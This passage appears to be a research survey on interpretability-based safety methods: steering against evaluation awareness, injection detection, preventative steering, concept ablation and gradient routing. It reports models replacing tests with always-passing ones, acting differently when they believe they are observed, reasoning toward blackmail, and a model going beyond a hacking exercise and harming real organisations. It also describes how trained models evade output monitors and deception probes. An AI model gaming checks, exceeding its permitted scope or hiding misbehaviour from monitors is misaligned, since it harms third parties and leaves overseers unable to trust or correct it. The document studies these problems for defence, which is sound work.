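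Before steering with a direction, testers should check whether it distinguishes tests from real use on prompts of a different kind from those used to find it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this by averaging each prompt's projection onto the direction over all its tokens, then measuring at every layer how well the averages distinguish the two kinds of prompt on a separate dataset. A direction that reflects only the format of its training prompts should fail this check. Even a direction that passes can still be ineffective for controlling behaviour, as probe directions often are.

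Using several steering directions helps only if they don't share a flaw. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, a model that stops representing "fiction" may treat a scenario as real, as the testers want, but it may also stop considering hypothetical consequences. Anthropic argued that its vectors were unlikely to contain a concept of good behaviour, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to ethics. Similar effects from a fiction vector and a testing vector would strengthen that argument, since the two have less in common.

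Loss of caution is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. A model needs some suspicion to notice either a test or a fraudulent user, so subtracting "Fake or suspicious content" could make it worse at noticing both. The increase in misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview fits this explanation well, because it consisted mainly of helping people with harmful requests. Part of the earlier result fits too, since Anthropic describes the misbehaviour in its longer scenarios as passive compliance rather than pursuit of the model's own goals.

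To separate the two, testers can compare scenarios that the model recognises with scenarios that it doesn't:

$$(\text{steered} - \text{unsteered})_{\text{recognised}} - (\text{steered} - \text{unsteered})_{\text{not recognised}}$$

If steering works by stopping the model from recognising tests, it should increase misaligned actions only in scenarios the model would otherwise recognise as tests. If it reduces caution in general, misaligned actions should rise by a similar amount in other scenarios too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest the first explanation. Misaligned actions rose by a few points in the sabotage scenarios, where the model always mentioned a test, and not at all in the financial crime scenarios, where it rarely did. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, and the model may have recognised the financial crime scenarios as tests without saying so. A better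 comparison would use more and less realistic versions of the same scenarios.

### Tests without steering

Prompting is an easier way to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also work partly as a hint to behave well, so some of the fall may not come from recognising a test.

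The same post compares behavior in tests with behavior in more ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, which was designed to tempt it. But it exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of a standard programming task. One task is weak evidence, but researchers use steering in tests to look for this kind of difference, and here it appeared in an unaltered model.

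Realistic tests also carry risks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

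### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

The incident also undermines the assumption that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes its victims are fictional has less reason to spare them. This belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

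Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes a similar finding from Google DeepMind's interpretability team about its Gemini models. Gemini's behavior in artificial scenarios depended on what it thought they were for. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game, and it once reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution.

An average can therefore hide a large effect. Suppose that, out of 100 scenarios, recognition prevents misconduct in 10 and encourages it in another 10. If steering removes recognition perfectly, the model will start to misbehave in the first 10 and stop in the second. The total number of scenarios with misconduct stays at 10, so a tester who looks only at that number will conclude that recognition makes no difference. Listing the scenarios that changed in each direction would avoid this mistake. Steering separately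 against "this is a test of my conduct" and "this is a game" would also help, because a vector for fiction may combine the two.

### Models that notice the steering

Steering may also let a model detect that it is being tested. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in 2025, Lindsey added concept vectors to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered yes and named the concept. It never answered yes when no vector had been added, though some models without safety training did.

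The ability was unreliable. At high injection strengths, the model talked about the concept without reporting that it had been injected. Sometimes it reported an injected thought only after it had begun to talk about the concept. In one reply it denied detecting anything, brought up amphitheatres, and then correctly said that the injected thought was about amphitheatres. A model that infers the concept from its own words shows less self-knowledge than one that reports the concept first.

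Models can also detect an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported the injections 0.3% of the time. But applying the model's final step to its earlier layers revealed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

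To test whether the model could identify which of nine concepts they had injected, researchers measured how much information its answers gave about the choice. This rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 bits with it. If all nine concepts were equally likely, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the answers given with the document carried about a third of the possible information.

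It is unclear what models are detecting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an alternative explanation by Lederman and Mahowald, in which the steered model assigns low probability to the preceding text and infers that something is wrong, without access to the injected vector itself. Lederman and Mahowald also found that models could often tell that something had happened but made up what it was. The distinction hardly matters for a safety test, because a model may become more careful even if it only detects that something is odd.

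Training makes models far better at detecting steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of injections when the concepts were absent from its training, with no false alarms on clean text. How well the models detected other kinds of steering vector depended closely on how similar those vectors were to the ones used in training. The paper concludes that testers cannot assume that steering will go undetected by the model.

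Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. On a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before training. A model could therefore suspect a test and still act on the altered activations. In all of these experiments, the researchers asked the model about injections or trained it to report them, which testers do not do in a safety test. None of the system cards' results shows a model becoming more careful because it noticed the vectors. If a model did, the steered test would understate how badly it behaves in real use. Testers could detect this if neutral vectors of equal size also made the model more cautious than it is without steering.

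## Using internal directions to shape training

A steering vector works only while someone applies it, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. Researchers can instead intervene during training, so that the model either never learns an unwanted behaviour or learns it in a part they can delete. The finished model then needs no intervention when it runs.

Training can have much the same effect as steering. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to get stuck in loops. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, its score on a mathematics test rose from 15.4% to between 39% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 weights at random positions raised it only to 16.3%. The useful weights mostly multiplied activation entries that hardly change from token to token, so an edit confined to those weights adds nearly the same vector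 to the residual stream at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked just as well. If fine-tuning can teach a model by shifting its activations in a fixed direction, researchers may be able to influence what it learns by acting on that direction during training.

### Adding the unwanted trait

Chen, Arditi and others introduced preventative steering in 2025. To keep a model from picking up a trait during fine-tuning, they add that trait's direction to the model's activations throughout training and stop adding it afterward.

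The direction is a persona vector, a difference of means for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, then choose the layer where steering with it has the strongest effect. Steering with the vector during fine-tuning means the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

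Suppose the training texts fit best when activations move 3 units along the trait's direction. Let $s$ be the part that the steering vector supplies and $w$ the part that the weights learn. Training reduces the error

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - s - w)^2$$

by changing $w$ until $s + w = 3$. Without steering, $w$ ends at 3. With $s = 3$, the error is already zero, so $w$ stays at 0 and the trait is absent once the vector is gone. With $s = 2$, the finished model keeps 1 unit of the trait. With $s = 5$, $w$ ends at −2, and the model shows less of the trait than it did before training. Nobody knows the right value in advance for a real dataset, and one vector may cover only part of what the data teach.

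Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested preventative steering against reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers by making those that earn high reward more likely. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number, using each number once, and return a solution and the code that tests it. The reward depended on passing the returned test, so the model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes. The steering vector was a difference of means between cheating and honest attempts. Steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles honestly than it did with the researchers' own method.

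Reinforcement learning may be a hard case for preventative steering. In ordinary fine-tuning, the texts are fixed, so the vector only changes how well the model already fits them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so a vector that pushes it towards cheating can make it generate more examples in which it cheats and earns reward.

A prompt can have a similar effect without access to activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and leaving it out after training, substantially reduced the broad misbehaviour in three settings, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, inoculation prompting had the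 same shortcomings as preventative steering.

Researchers have also tried teaching the inoculation at an earlier stage of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one model was treated this way and then fine-tuned on risky advice. On questions like those in training, it gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 49% for an untreated model. On other questions, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompts did better on questions like those in training and about equally well on the others.

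*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could show no misbehavior on standard tests yet misbehave when a prompt contained cues resembling the training examples, though less often than models that were not inoculated. The study did not test preventative steering, but models trained with that method should also be tested on such prompts, because removing the vector after training doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about the trait.

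### Taking a direction away

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and others proposed in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning so that the model cannot learn to use them. It is meant to control unintended generalisation, where a model trained on a narrow set of examples learns something broader than its developers wanted.

As in steering, removal sets an activation's projection onto a direction $v$ of length 1 to zero, but here it does so on every training run. The error then no longer depends on how far the activation extends along $v$. If $g$ is the error's gradient at the ablated activation (the list of how fast the error changes with each entry), the gradient that reaches the original activation is

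$$g - (g\cdot v)\,v$$

which has no component along $v$. With $g = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, only $(0, 4)$ gets through. Training can therefore improve the model's answers only by changing other directions.

This difference matters when the model can fit the examples in two ways. Suppose fitting them again takes a total of 3 units, which can come from an unwanted persona or a narrow skill, and training changes both equally fast.

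| During training | Persona learned | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Persona vector added at 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Persona vector added at 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Persona direction removed | 0 | 3 |

Preventative steering at full strength stops the model from learning the persona, but it also stops it from learning the skill. Removing the direction makes the model rely on the skill instead. In a real model, steering will rarely replace a skill so completely, but the example shows how preventative steering could leave a model less capable. Removal fails if the second route is another way of representing the same persona, because the model then learns all 3 units of the persona there.

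The method also needs the right directions. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* found candidates by training sparse autoencoders on two models before any fine-tuning, then fine-tuning the models on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice. Breaking down the change in average activations into the autoencoders' features picked out features for villains and gaslighting. A developer could run a trial fine-tuning to find such features, then start again from the original model with those directions removed. This would help only with harmful effects that the trial had revealed.

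### Building a part that can be removed

Gradient routing deals with the problem of finding the right part by deciding in advance which part will learn what. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let each example change only selected parts of the network. In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_i$ on example $z$ is

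$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i(z)$ is a mask. A mask of 1 gives the usual update and a mask of 0 gives none. The whole network still runs on every example, so the mask affects only what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues actually put the masks on activations, blocking the gradient as it travels backwards through the network.

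In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 303 million parameters and reserved a single entry of the residual stream for the word "California". When the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only that entry in layers 6 to 18. After training, increasing the entry's value made the model write about California, so the researchers had a steering direction without having to search for one. Words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" had also become associated with the entry, although their gradients had not been restricted in this way.

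One way to remove a capability is to add neurons to the network, route the relevant examples to them during training, and delete them at the end. An experiment tested a version of this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using existing neurons and routing only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the immediate damage was not specific to hazardous knowledge. After the model was trained briefly on ordinary text and then on two hazardous examples, its error remained 0.18 above the original level on hazardous text but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This is better evidence that the method separated hazardous knowledge from other knowledge, though an increase of 0.18 is a modest loss.

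Labels for hazardous texts are rarely complete, so if a developer deletes the labelled texts before training, the model still learns from the ones the filter missed. Gradient routing can limit this learning through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose predicting biology texts well takes a total contribution of 10, and the removable part of the model has already learned from labelled texts to supply 9. An unlabelled text then leaves an error of 1, and if both parts learn equally fast, the rest of the model learns to supply only 0.5. If the developer had deleted the labelled texts, the rest of the model could have learned to supply all 10 from the unlabelled ones. In tests on simple children's stories, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did whenever labels were incomplete, but it did worse on the material it was meant to keep.

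Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They sorted the training text into three groups and masked the updates to the weights themselves, so that less of the unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest of the model.

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | The whole model | Only the removable part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | Everything |
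| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |

The last row trains the model to cope without the part that it will lose.

They measured leakage on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the model's ability in Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

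In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove what it had learned about biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. At the same performance on other subjects, this model performed worse on biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles. Reaching a given performance on general subjects took about 5% more computation than ordinary training.

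The removal was also hard to undo. When the researchers trained the model on biology again, it needed 92 million tokens to match an unfiltered model. The model with the stricter filter needed the same amount, but a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. This is roughly what we would expect if RMU leaves much of the knowledge in place, as other studies of unlearning suggest. However, these are very small models, and the study measured prediction error, not the ability to do anything dangerous. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt.

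Building a part during training has advantages over searching for one afterwards. Cloud and colleagues note that methods that look for circuits after training have had only modest success, and cite work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers deleted the neurons associated with it. If training has spread a capability over many parts, even a good search may miss some of them. But developers can build parts only for capabilities they thought of beforehand. Cloud and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to which data they routed, where they sent it and how strong the masks were. The overlap between hazardous and harmless knowledge also remains a problem.

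A developer can remove the part for some users and keep it for others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, beside a large module for general knowledge. A single training run approximates five models trained on differently filtered data. A developer could then include the virology module for a biosecurity laboratory and leave it out for the public.

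### Routing reward hacking

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to reinforcement learning in a method called GRAFT. It assumes a monitor that catches only some cheating. In their number puzzles, the monitor could recognise a test that always passes but not two other tricks, one of which was dropping the rule that the model must use each number once.

GRAFT leaves the original weights unchanged and adds two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block, a permanent set and a temporary set that is deleted after training. The model produces its answers with both sets switched on. If the monitor flags an answer, only the temporary set learns from it, with twice the usual update. Otherwise both sets learn from it. GRAFT also trains the permanent set on its own, using other programming problems, where cheating isn't possible.

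Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Training both sets on everything and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so the routing was essential.

The monitor had never flagged the other tricks, yet they didn't spread during training, probably because the model was already earning full reward with the trick the monitor recognised and gained nothing by trying others. That explanation doesn't apply to a second experiment, which trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of programming transcripts, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating transcripts. When a prompt later told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest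 transcripts. Without that prompt, cheating rates were so low for most methods that the test could barely distinguish between them. The experiment also used only one training run per method.

GRAFT can fail if cheating takes over before the model has learned to do the task, because training then has no honest answers left to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the neurons that the researchers delete.

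### What fine-tuning reuses

A developer who wants to block, supply or remove a direction during training needs some idea of what the training will change. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of the models had acquired backdoors or emergent misalignment. Others had gone through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. They used this finding to identify the neurons behind the new behaviours and to build audits that check the weights for hidden behaviour.

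*Feature Drift* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained on a base model could rebuild the activations of its chat version about as well as those of the base model. Chat training had changed when the features were active. Some of the base model's features had become active on harmful instructions, and intervening on them confirmed that they contributed to refusals.

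If fine-tuning mostly recombines existing functions, a developer can list many of the functions it might use before training starts, but the list doesn't show which of them training on a given dataset will use. In that case, it is also more plausible that a direction measured beforehand will keep its meaning during training, which preventative steering and concept ablation both require.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend on examples that look irrelevant. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, all with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as without fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the examples were instead clean ones with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the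 special prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

Their explanation can be written as two equations. Let $a$ be how strongly the model connects the trait with the task, and $b$ how strongly it connects the trait with the special prompt. The bad examples always contain both, so they require only $a + b = 1$, and training tends to meet this requirement mainly by increasing $a$. The trait then stays confined to that task. Clean examples show the task without the special prompt or the trait, which requires $a = 0$. This leaves $b = 1$, so the prompt can now bring out the trait on other tasks too. Nobody could have predicted this from the bad examples alone, or from a list of the features they activate. Lindsey says Anthropic now needs interpretability partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

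### Training against an internal readout

Developers could also put an internal measurement into the training objective, for example by lowering a model's reward whenever a probe detects deception. One reason to do this is that activations may be closer to the cause of deception than the output is. A model can learn to write honest-sounding text while still planning to deceive, and training that penalizes only the text would reward this. However, the model may instead learn to represent the same plan where the probe doesn't read it. The developers would then still have a deceptive model but would have lost one way to detect the deception.

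A small calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose two activations, neither of which can be negative, contribute equally to cheating, and the probe reads only the first. Cheating earns reward, the probe's reading carries a penalty of strength $\lambda$, and large activations have a small cost. Training maximises

$$(h_1 + h_2) - \lambda h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1^2 + h_2^2)$$

Without a penalty, both activations settle at 1 and the amount of cheating is 2. With $\lambda = 1$, $h_1$ falls to 0 but $h_2$ stays at 1. The penalty halves the cheating, but the probe now reads zero and can't detect the rest. A larger penalty doesn't reduce it further. If the probe had read both activations, the same penalty would have stopped the cheating completely.

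The outcome therefore depends on whether the model has another way to produce the behaviour, and real models may have many. In the experiments on truthfulness, for instance, edits at randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits at the heads with the most accurate probes.

The clearest experiments on this danger use monitors that check outputs. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, a penalty for flagged answers eliminated the trick that the monitor detected, but the model learned to break the rule that each number be used once, and did so in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. Someone relying on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. In a simpler test, a small model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When detected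 words were penalised, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

Cloud and colleagues had found the same pattern in a small grid world with two kinds of target, one of which the agent was supposed to avoid. The agent lost reward for reaching the wrong target only when the trainers could see which one it had reached. It learned to avoid the wrong target when observed, and to head for it when unobserved if that target was nearby. Gradient routing with labels on 5% of cases gave results comparable to those of other methods with six times as many labels.

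Probes could be easier or harder to evade than these monitors. A model trained by trial and error has to produce an undetected form of cheating by chance before reward can reinforce it. But if developers put a probe's reading directly into the error that training minimises, training can use the gradient to lower that reading. Probes could be harder to evade if they recognise several kinds of cheating that look different in the output. Ward and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to misbehave undetected, including a 2026 study by Taufeeque and others that used deception probes in reinforcement learning.

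Most successes with internal signals come from uses other than rewarding the model for a low probe reading. Preventative steering, for example, reduced cheating in the same puzzles. GRAFT uses its monitor only to decide which neurons learn from an answer, so the model gets no extra reward for a cheat that the monitor misses. Its monitors read text, but the same approach could use a probe. Ward and colleagues mention a blog post that used steering vectors, without any labels, to initialize two removable sets of weights.

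Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors use some for penalties and others for routing. It would make sense to keep at least one probe out of training, and to train new probes on the finished model, because once a model has been trained to lower a probe's reading, a low reading from that probe is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.
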